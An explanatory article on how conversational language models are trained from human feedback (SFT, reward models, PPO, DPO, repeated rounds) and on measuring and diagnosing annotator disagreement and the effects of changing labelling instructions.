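# Training conversational models on diverging annotator feedback, and the effects of repeated fine-tuning

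## How a conversational model is trained on human judgements

A conversational model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a language model that answers questions and carries out requests in dialogue. A company first pretrains the model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. In post-training, the company adjusts the model using examples of good answers and people's judgements of the answers it produces. The company pays or invites people, called annotators, to write the examples or judge the model's answers. Annotators follow labelling instructions, which are written rules for what counts as a good answer.

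Without post-training, a model continues whatever text it receives. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then went on to write about Florida's governor, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, wrote two sentences about Bush and stopped.

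The best-known method of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People define the goal and refine it during training, so engineers don't have to write it as a formula in advance (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games. The standard recipe for language models comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Their annotators preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues note that they fitted the model to the stated preferences of their own annotators and researchers, not to "human values" in any broader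 sense.

Those annotators sometimes disagreed, as is common in this work. Suppose a user asks how to sleep better and there are two possible answers (adapted from a pair of Lambert's). Answer A briefly advises keeping regular hours, avoiding caffeine late in the day, and making the bedroom dark and quiet. Answer B is detailed, with a plan for tonight, a list of daily habits, and a note on when to see a doctor. Neither answer is wrong, and of a hundred annotators who see both, 60 prefer A.

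A round of training is one cycle of collecting new human data and retraining the model on it. After one round, or after ten, the model might give A every time, give A to about 60 users in 100, or write something of middling length. The outcome depends on both the vote and how the training turns judgements into changes in the model.

### Example answers and supervised fine-tuning

A round of the InstructGPT recipe starts with people writing good answers to prompts, which are the texts that users send to the model. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to do this, selecting them with a screening test. The training set for this step had about 13,000 prompts. The contractors wrote most of them, and the rest came from people trying out earlier models on OpenAI's website.

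Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the language model to imitate the example answers. The task is the same as in pretraining, namely to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word), but all the texts now consist of a prompt and an answer. Training reduces a quantity called the cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})\right]$$

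Here $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is the example answer to it, which is $T$ tokens long. The answer's $t$-th token is $y_t$, and $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it. $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the token the annotator wrote, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}$ is the average over all prompt-answer pairs in the dataset.

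The loss would be zero if the model gave every token of every example a probability of 1. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3, so the examples to which the model gives the lowest probability contribute most. Engineers mask the prompt's tokens, which leaves them out of the sum, because they want the model to write answers rather than users' questions.

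SFT gives no negative feedback. The model is trained to copy every example, and nothing in the formula marks one answer as better than another. This causes difficulty when two annotators answer the same prompt differently.

### Comparisons and the reward model

Writing good answers is slow, and a model that only imitates people will struggle to do better than the people it copies. Comparing answers is easier than writing them. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that a person can judge a performance without being able to produce it, and that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. So in the next step, the fine-tuned model writes several answers to the same prompt and annotators choose between them.

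Each choice yields a preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a label marking the preferred one. To collect pairs faster, Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank between four and nine answers at a time for about 33,000 prompts, which gave between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Lambert puts the price of a single human preference label in 2026 at about a dollar or more. The InstructGPT annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When annotators favour different answers in the same pair, as the hundred do with A and B, the pair has diverging preferences.

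The later steps need scores for far more answers than annotators could read, so engineers train a reward model, a model that learns from human judgements to give any answer a score. They usually start from the SFT model and replace its last layer, the part that produces tokens, with one that produces a single number. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one answer is preferred:

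$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r_\phi(x,A)}}{e^{\,r_\phi(x,A)} + e^{\,r_\phi(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,A) - r_\phi(x,B)\big)$$

The left-hand side is the probability that an annotator who sees prompt $x$ prefers answer A to answer B. The reward model, with parameters $\phi$, gives answer A the score $r_\phi(x,A)$ and answer B the score $r_\phi(x,B)$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where $e$ is about 2.718, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, about 73% if A scores one point higher than B, and about 88% if A scores two points higher.

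Training adjusts $\phi$ so that the formula gives a high probability to the choices the annotators made. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding five points to every answer's score leaves them unchanged. The formula also assumes that each answer has one underlying strength and that people's choices are noisy signs of it. This assumption is more doubtful when annotators disagree because they like different things than when they disagree because some of them were careless.

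### Optimising the policy against the reward model

The last step changes the conversational model itself. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and treat it as assigning a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. Ouyang and colleagues used a further 31,000 prompts, this time without human labels. The policy wrote an answer to a prompt, the reward model scored it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusted the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

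High scores are not the whole aim. The reward model has only seen answers of the kind that the earlier model wrote, and its scores mean less the further the policy moves away from them. Engineers therefore keep a frozen copy of the earlier version, usually the SFT model, as the reference model, and they penalise the policy for departing from it. The full objective is:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big]$$

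$\max_\theta$ means finding the parameters $\theta$ that make the expression after it as large as possible. $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over prompts. The inner average, with $y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$ beneath it, is over answers $y$ that the policy writes to prompt $x$, and $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for each answer. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model.

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's answers, and it is zero when the policy and the reference model agree exactly. $\beta$ is the weight on $D_{\text{KL}}$, and their product is the KL penalty.

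If the policy gives an answer twice as often as the reference model does, that answer loses about 0.07 points of reward when $\beta = 0.1$, because the logarithm of 2 is about 0.69. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model, and a smaller one lets it move further away to increase its reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives a second reason for the penalty, besides the reward model's limited range: it preserves variety, whereas a policy that pursued reward alone could collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. Preserving variety matters a good deal when a question has two defensible answers.

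### Direct preference optimisation

The procedure above has many moving parts. It needs a policy, a reference model and a reward model at once, and the policy must keep writing new answers while it trains. Rafailov and colleagues proposed a shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss is:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(y_w) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_\theta(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

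In each preference pair, $y_w$ is the answer that the annotator preferred (the winner) and $y_l$ is the other (the loser). $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs in the dataset, and $\pi_\theta$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, $\beta$ and $\sigma$ are defined as before. The ratio $\rho_\theta(y)$ compares how likely an answer $y$ is under the policy with how likely it was under the reference model. $\beta$ times the logarithm of that ratio serves as the reward model's score. The rest of the formula is the same as in the Bradley-Terry model.

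At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both ratios equal 1, both logarithms are zero, and the loss on every pair is $-\log \tfrac{1}{2}$, or about 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, if training then doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, the loss on that pair falls only to about 0.63. Pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order get the largest corrections.

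Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO only on models of up to 6 billion parameters. A year later, Meta used it successfully on a model with 405 billion.

### The next round

At the end of a round the company has a new model, and that model can write the answers for annotators to compare next. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the comparison and optimisation steps could repeat indefinitely in this way, though most of their own comparisons still came from SFT models. Two years on, repetition was routine. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of its Llama 3 models, describes six rounds of post-training, each of which went roughly like this:

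1. Annotators held conversations with several recent models. At each turn they saw two answers from two different models, chose one, and marked how strongly they preferred it on a scale of four levels. They could also edit the winner to improve it.
2. Meta trained a reward model on all the preference data it had gathered so far, leaving out pairs whose two answers the annotators had found close in quality.
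3. The latest conversational model wrote between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt, and the reward model picked the best one. These winners, together with other machine-written text and a small amount of human writing, became the examples for SFT.
4. After SFT came DPO with $\beta$ at 0.1, mostly on the newest batches of preference pairs. Meta had also tried PPO and found that DPO needed less computing power and gave better results.

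In this loop, annotators' preferences influence each new model twice, once when the reward model selects the answers for SFT to imitate and again in DPO. Meta describes SFT as starting from the pretrained model, which suggests that one round affects the next mainly through the data. The earlier model writes both the answers that the later one learns to imitate and the answers that annotators choose between. If the models mostly write brief answers by the fifth round, annotators will seldom see a detailed one to vote for, so the effect of ten rounds cannot be calculated by multiplying the effect of one round by ten.

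Meta's engineers found too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies in the data from the early rounds, and wrote rules to remove or rebalance them. They also found that training the largest model on its own programming answers did not help and could make it worse, until they ran the code and fed the errors back to the model.

Lambert reports that, as of 2026, leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude go through many rounds of training, although their makers have not published the full details. Some newer recipes use fewer successive versions: engineers train several specialist models in parallel, such as one for mathematics and one for programming, and then train one final model to match them all.

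Human judgement also plays a smaller part in training than it once did. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek scores easily checked answers with fixed rules and test cases. For the rest, it has replaced the usual reward model with a language model that judges answers against written criteria, or rubrics, and needs only a small set of human annotations. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) finds similar criteria in the training of Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, while the AI judge in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) still learns from preference pairs. No test case can settle whether A or B is the better answer about sleep, so the training signal for such questions still comes from somebody's preference, whether annotators expressed it in a comparison or an engineer wrote it into a rubric.

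## Why annotators disagree and how disagreement is measured

Of the hundred annotators who saw the two answers about sleep, 40 chose the detailed one. Some of them may have misread an answer or clicked in a hurry, while others may want more detail than the majority does. A company that trains on their votes needs to distinguish mistakes from preferences, because it only has reason to correct the mistakes. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, use the term "human label variation" for disagreement that reflects different legitimate viewpoints. They object that preference datasets routinely reduce it to one label.

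### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is raw percentage agreement, the share of cases in which two annotators give the same label. For the sleep question, it is the chance that two annotators picked at random from the hundred chose the same answer:

$$\frac{60\times 59 + 40\times 39}{100\times 99} \approx 0.515$$

When annotators split 60–40 on an item, two of them chosen at random agree about 52% of the time, hardly more often than the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

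The 73% agreement among InstructGPT's annotators is a raw figure of this kind. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) reports about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. If every pair of answers divided people in the same proportion, 73% agreement would correspond to a split of about 84 to 16, and 63% to about 75 to 25. Real datasets, however, mix obvious choices with near ties. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is for annotators who had all passed the same screening test and the second is for two quite different groups.

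Raw agreement also includes agreement by luck. Cohen's kappa subtracts it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement below chance.

Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 pairs, each made up of a brief answer and a detailed one:

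| | Second annotator chose detailed | Second annotator chose brief | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator chose detailed | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| First annotator chose brief | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 65 + 5 = 70 pairs, so $p_o = 0.70$. Each of them picks the detailed answer 80% of the time, so by chance alone they would both pick it in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and both pick the brief one in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. That makes $p_e = 0.68$, and

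$$\kappa = \frac{0.70 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} \approx 0.06$$

The 70% looks respectable, but two people who never read the answers and picked "detailed" four times in five would do almost as well.

Kappa depends on how the researcher labels the answers, though. Suppose the software shows the two answers in random order and the researcher records "first" or "second" instead of "detailed" or "brief". Each annotator then picks "first" about half the time, chance agreement drops to 50%, and the same judgements give a kappa of 0.40. This is higher than the 0.06 from the "detailed" and "brief" labels because it counts a shared liking for detail as agreement rather than chance. With chance at 50%, InstructGPT's 73% agreement becomes a kappa of about 0.46 and Anthropic's 63% about 0.26.

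Many annotation tasks also ask how strong a preference is, but plain kappa penalises a small difference in strength as much as a complete reversal. Quadratic weighted kappa penalises each disagreement by the square of its distance on the scale. On a five-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", a disagreement between opposite ends is penalised 16 times as much as a disagreement of one step.

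Cohen's kappa compares two annotators who have labelled the same items. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of annotators, and with gaps in the data:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between labels for the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. The researcher chooses how to measure the distance between two labels. In the example above, $D_o$ is 0.30 and $D_e$ is about 0.32, which gives an alpha of 0.07, almost the same as kappa.

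None of these numbers reveals a cause. A careless group and a group with sharply different tastes can produce the same alpha.

### What annotators disagree about

Finding the causes of disagreement requires reading the pairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Diverging Preferences* for two datasets whose makers had previously published only combined labels. In MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs, four annotators compared the answers in each pair, chose one or declared a tie, and marked a preference as slight or significant. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators per pair scored each answer's helpfulness separately from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point gap between the two scores as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

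A pair counts as diverging here if annotators favoured different answers, unless all of them had only slight preferences or none. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverge. Annotators had significant preferences on both sides in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Agreement, measured by quadratic weighted kappa, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, which is low for data that engineers usually treat as a single verdict per pair.

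The share of diverging pairs rises with the number of annotators per pair, so it should be interpreted with that number in mind. If nine people in ten prefer one answer, three annotators will disagree 27% of the time, and four will disagree 34% of the time. A dataset with one annotator per pair has no diverging pairs, even if people disagree about the answers. For the sleep question, a panel of four would split about 85% of the time.

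Zhang and colleagues then sorted the causes of divergence into ten categories in four classes. Divergence on a single pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to about 160%.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The prompt allows more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
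| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, invented facts or broken output | 14% | 24% |

A task can be unclear because its instructions have more than one reasonable interpretation. For example, when a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server (a database program), one answer described the virtues of PostgreSQL in the first person, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

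In one example from the style class, a user asked whether gold or silver makes a better necklace for a gift. One answer listed factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. The sleep question also belongs to this class.

Annotators disagreed about refusals when a user asked for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. One answer declined the request, while the other called it a fascinating question and began to help.

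Annotators can disagree because some of them miss an error. In one number theory example, a user asked for an algorithm to find a generator of a multiplicative group. One answer proposed the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers and does not find generators. An annotator who doesn't know the mathematics could easily miss this.

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, and errors contribute to at most a quarter of diverging pairs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than mistakes. They also found that standard reward models hardly distinguish these contested pairs from those annotators agree on. The zeros in the HelpSteer2 column probably result more from the prompts than from the annotators, since MultiPref includes prompts from a dataset that Anthropic built to test harmful requests.

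The percentages are rough. Zhang and colleagues developed the categories on 100 diverging pairs from each dataset, then three of them independently labelled 50 more from each. Their agreement about the causes had a kappa of just under 0.6 and an alpha between 0.62 and 0.68. They also had to infer other people's reasons, and when two answers differed in length, they couldn't tell an annotator's random click from a real disagreement about length.

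### Whether the labels are preferences at all

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that researchers should check whether annotators have preferences at all before asking how to combine different ones. They draw on sixty years of work on surveys and decision-making. In 1964 the public opinion researcher Philip Converse reported that people asked the same political question months apart often gave close to random answers. Later researchers found that responses shift dramatically when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option. Similarly, an annotator who has to choose between two answers sometimes has no real preference between them.

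Their first test uses PRISM, a dataset collected with disagreement in mind. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Many of the conversations were about personal values or controversial subjects. Up to four models replied to each opening message. The participant rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it. The conversation then continued with the top-rated model, which offered two replies at each turn.

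Kirk and colleagues gave participants no rules about what makes a reply good, and told the models to keep replies within 50 words so that length would not decide the ratings. Participants' preferences still differed. In the US sample, even the most popular model would be a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when shown beside three others picked at random.

Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM for participants who had rated an identical reply to an identical prompt from the same model more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They found 44 cases and sorted them into four types:

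- A non-attitude is a response from somebody who has no opinion and answers because the task requires it. One participant gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues put 25 cases here, and would exclude such ratings or give them less weight.
- People build a constructed preference on the spot, out of whatever they happen to notice. A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from one participant, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. There were 14 such cases. The remedy is to ask the question better and to interpret the answers with caution.
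- A measurement artefact comes from the task or the interface. One participant gave scores of 47 and 1 to a reply that merely repeated the prompt. For these 4 cases, the remedy is to repair the task or screen the annotators.
- A genuine preference reflects what the annotator values, even if the view is not quite settled. The only case was a pair of scores, 63 and 85, for a reply that agreed with a political statement. These belong in the training data, and methods that respect differences between people are appropriate for them.

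The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of the 44 inconsistent cases, not of all ratings. The search could not show how common non-attitudes are among people who happened to answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar content were non-attitudes, but this result was almost guaranteed because they had used the type of content as evidence when classifying each case.

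Some of the 44 may have more ordinary explanations. Kirk and colleagues report a spike of ratings at exactly 50, the slider's default position, and several of the published examples contain a 50. In one, a user thanks the model for its advice, and the reply, which mentions the investment tips it has just given, gets 100 and 50. That exchange is unlikely to recur word for word in another conversation, so the model probably produced the same reply twice at that turn, and the participant rated one copy and left the other alone. If so, the interface caused the difference, and requiring people to move the slider would fix it. Context may matter too, because a plain greeting can look worse beside three livelier ones.

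### What similar prompts can and cannot show

The second test uses *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 annotators each rated 150 prompts for harmfulness, from 0 to 100. Li and colleagues excluded eight others who failed attention checks, so gross carelessness does not easily explain the results that follow.

No annotator rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar prompts. They converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and kept pairs whose embeddings had a similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. This left seven pairs of prompts and 673 pairs of ratings. In 240 of the rating pairs (36%), the annotator's two scores were at least 15 points apart.

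However, embeddings are good at picking up a shared topic, and two prompts on the same topic can deserve very different ratings. Li and colleagues deliberately built their collection this way, using a language model to write eleven versions of each original prompt that kept the topic but raised the harm step by step. When Ghafouri and colleagues examined the seven pairs more closely, they judged that four differed in harm. By the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, nearly half, are ones where the annotator noticed a difference and gave a clearly higher score to the prompt that Ghafouri and colleagues also considered more harmful.

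The other three pairs make a better test, since one of the researchers judged the two prompts in each to be equivalent. In these pairs, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, an annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan to maximise its power while suppressing automatic shutdown. But the annotators as a group also rated the first prompt higher, at 80 on average against 65. Perhaps "maximise power output" sounds more like engineering than sabotage, in which case the two prompts were not equivalent to the annotators.

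A pair of prompts about finding weaknesses in software is more convincing. The average ratings were almost identical, at 48 and 49, yet 22% of annotators changed their rating by more than 30 points, some up and some down. A difference between the prompts that everybody could see would be an unlikely explanation for this. But this is only one pair, and a stronger test would use several rewordings that independent readers had agreed were equivalent.

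Ghafouri and colleagues claim that filtering out inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts. To measure inconsistency, they grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation in random sets of the same annotator's ratings to get an "inconsistency ratio". The more consistent annotators, those with ratios below the median, rated prompts as more harmful than the others did, by 13 points on average. Age, education, politics and similar traits barely predicted the ratio, so a company could not use them to screen out inconsistent annotators in advance.

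The ratio compares ratings of different prompts, so it shares the embeddings' weakness to a greater degree. An annotator who rates a mild question about privacy 10 and a stalker's request 90 may get a high ratio because they read carefully, while one who rates everything about privacy 70 gets a low ratio. The stricter annotators may be more consistent only in that they judge by topic.

The 18.6% is also doubtful. The appendix describes simulations with five annotators per prompt, in which 17 verdicts flipped when only low-ratio annotators voted and 11 flipped when only high-ratio annotators did. Seventeen prompts out of 150 is 11%, and the published figure seems to come from adding the two counts. Li and colleagues had chosen mostly borderline prompts, where a small change in who votes can easily change the majority among five annotators. The simulations show that the choice of annotators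 matters for borderline prompts, but not that the excluded annotators lacked real preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators this way would improve a reward model.

The simplest way to test whether an annotator's judgements are stable is to ask the same person the same question again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, then judged the same pairs three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The figure was 74% where they had first called an answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample was very small, but *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a similar finding that annotators respond inconsistently about 25% of the time across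 four language tasks. The survey also lists fatigue, question order and finely graded scales among the task features that can increase disagreement.

A simple model helps interpret the 68% figure. Suppose each annotator has a fixed preference but reports the opposite one time in five. Two reports from the same person then match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two people with identical preferences would also match only 68% of the time, so annotators can disagree often without having different preferences.

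This much noise alone would not explain the vote on sleep, however. If all hundred annotators preferred A, the vote would be about 80 to 20. On this model, a vote of 60 to 40 means that about 67 annotators prefer A and 33 prefer B, so noise makes the group look more evenly divided than it is.

### Telling the causes apart

Retesting finds unstable judgements, but it can miss plain errors, because a person may make the same mistake twice. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, detected errors by asking annotators for reasons. Four annotators read 500 short texts, each with a statement, decided whether the statement followed from the text, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a sentence to justify every label. At least a month later, the same annotators saw all the justifications without names, including their own, and marked the ones that made sense. A label counted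 as an error if nobody who had given it still accepted their own reason for it.

One text gave the price of a newspaper insert as "5 or 6 cents". An annotator concluded that it could cost as much as five dollars, but rejected this reasoning on review. Errors of this kind appeared in 38% of the texts. Removing the labels that annotators rejected when reviewing their own work raised alpha from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only labels that the other annotators found reasonable raised it to 0.69, but this is less informative because removing labels that colleagues reject is bound to increase agreement. After the self-check, texts still had an average of 1.5 different labels. The task is much narrower than judging a chatbot's answers, but it shows that the same data can contain both errors and legitimate variation, and that annotators can tell some of them apart.

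Neither method detects annotators who understand a criterion differently. One person takes "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that an annotator who always reads it as "informative" can pass every consistency check. To find such differences, researchers have to ask annotators what they took the word to mean, or define it for them and see whether their choices change.

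Together, these checks make a workable test for a diverging pair:

| Cause of the disagreement | How to recognise it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator rejects their own reason on review | Correct or remove the label |
| Unstable judgement | The choice changes when the same pair returns days later, or when the answers swap places | Ask again, offer "no preference", or give the label less weight |
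| Different readings of a criterion | The choice is stable, but changes once the instructions define the criterion | Rewrite the criterion and collect new labels |
| Difference of taste | The choice survives all the other checks | Keep both sides of the vote |

On the sleep question, an annotator who chose B because they overlooked A's advice about caffeine made an error. An annotator who chooses B on Monday and A on Thursday has at most a weak preference. Others may have chosen B because they took "helpful" to mean "complete", and would choose A if the instructions said "easy to act on tonight". The remaining annotators who chose B prefer more detail.

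The 60 annotators who chose A need the same checks. If a company checks only the minority's labels, it removes the minority's mistakes but keeps the majority's, which makes A look more popular than it is. Checking every label would be expensive, so Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset of items, which is enough to estimate how noisy a dataset is but not to identify the mistakes in each pair.

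The hardest distinction to draw is between how an annotator interprets a criterion and what they prefer. An annotator who thinks a helpful answer is a complete one may have misunderstood the company's criterion, or may be expressing the kind of preference the company wanted to learn. Which it is depends on whether the company has decided what "helpful" should mean, and it can change that decision by revising the labelling instructions.

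## What happens to the labels when the labelling instructions change

Companies often revise their labelling instructions while they are still collecting data. Ouyang and colleagues changed the instructions for InstructGPT throughout the project, to clear up confusing passages and because they were still working out what they wanted to measure. The same label can then mean different things depending on when an annotator gave it. In *PrionNER* (2026), a dataset of medical papers on prion diseases, annotators marked "brain" as an anatomical location and "died" as a complication under the final rules but not under the early ones.

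Labels can differ between rounds for three reasons:

- The company has changed the instructions.
- New annotators have joined, or the existing ones have had more practice.
- The model has changed, so annotators have different answers to compare.

Only a change in the instructions can make a carefully assigned old label wrong by current standards. Inexperienced annotators make the early labels noisier, and new answers don't affect the validity of the old labels.

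When developing InstructGPT, OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Suppose one answer about sleep gives a full plan but gets the dose of a supplement wrong, while another is accurate but lacks detail. An annotator could correctly choose the first for training and the second for evaluation. A retest across the two sets of instructions would make this annotator look unstable, so retests are only informative when the instructions stay the same.

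Meta's Llama 2 (2023) illustrates the other two reasons. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, with 5,561 in the first and 249,356 in the last. Annotators marked each chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better or unsure". Over time, the share of "negligibly better or unsure" ratings rose sharply and the share of "significantly better" ratings fell. Meta attributes this to improved versions of the model writing the answers, because two good answers are hard to tell apart.

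This is plausible, but other things changed at the same time. Meta was adding annotators and asking for harder prompts, and the existing annotators were gaining experience. The average answer also grew from 159 to 259 tokens. The later labels were harder to learn from. Meta's helpfulness reward model matched the annotator's choice on 81% of the "significantly better" pairs but only 55% of the "negligibly better or unsure" ones.

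Repeating a fixed comparison in every batch helps separate the causes of a change in the labels. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), OpenAI used a similar check for "labeler drift", a gradual shift in the criteria annotators use. Most batches included comparisons between summaries from one unchanging model and a set of reference summaries. The share of choices favouring each side stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the annotators' criteria had not moved much. The check only tracks an average, so it would miss two groups of annotators moving in opposite directions.

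### How annotators respond to a revision

Suppose a company has annotators compare brief answers like A with detailed ones like B on many health questions. It first tells them to prefer answers that are easy to act on, and they choose the brief answer in 70% of the comparisons. The company then decides that its model leaves out too much and tells annotators to prefer the answer that "covers what the user needs to know". They now choose the brief answer in only 20% of the comparisons.

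It would be a mistake to conclude that a fifth of the annotators reject the new policy. Of a hundred annotators judging one pair, the votes might break down like this:

| Response to the revision | Annotators | Votes for brief | Votes for detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply the new rule as the company meant it | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Keep using the old rule | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Read the new wording differently | 10 | 6 | 4 |
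| Total | 100 | 20 | 80 |

The 20 annotators who keep using the old rule, including the 6 whose votes happen to match the new policy, need a reminder. The 10 who read the wording differently may think that a tired person needs to know only three or four things. A reminder won't help them, because the company hasn't said how much a user needs to know.

*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) finds a similar split by inferring from people's labels which rules they follow. Some annotators marked an exchange as unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, even if the model responded safely. They had misunderstood the task, which was to judge only the model's response. Others marked a response as unsafe because it deflected a harmful remark without challenging it, and the written policy did not make clear whether deflection was enough. Clearer task instructions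 would help the first group, but for the second the company has to decide whether deflection is enough.

Direct measurements of agreement as instructions are revised mostly come from language research, where the tasks are narrower than judging a chatbot's answers. For *The Causal News Corpus* (Tan, Hürriyetoğlu and colleagues, 2022), five annotators decided whether sentences from news about protests described a cause and its effect. The team discussed each early round and then revised the instructions. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from 0.30 in the second round to 0.48 in the third, although the team had also split the annotators into two groups in between. The instructions then stopped changing, and alpha fell to 0.26 in the fourth round. Most of the fall came from one annotator, without whom alpha would have been 0.39. The fourth batch was also much larger than earlier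 ones.

*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), which studies arguments with unstated parts, reports a steeper rise, from 0.02 to 0.45 over three sets of texts. One annotator remained inconsistent, especially near the end of each set, which suggests fatigue.

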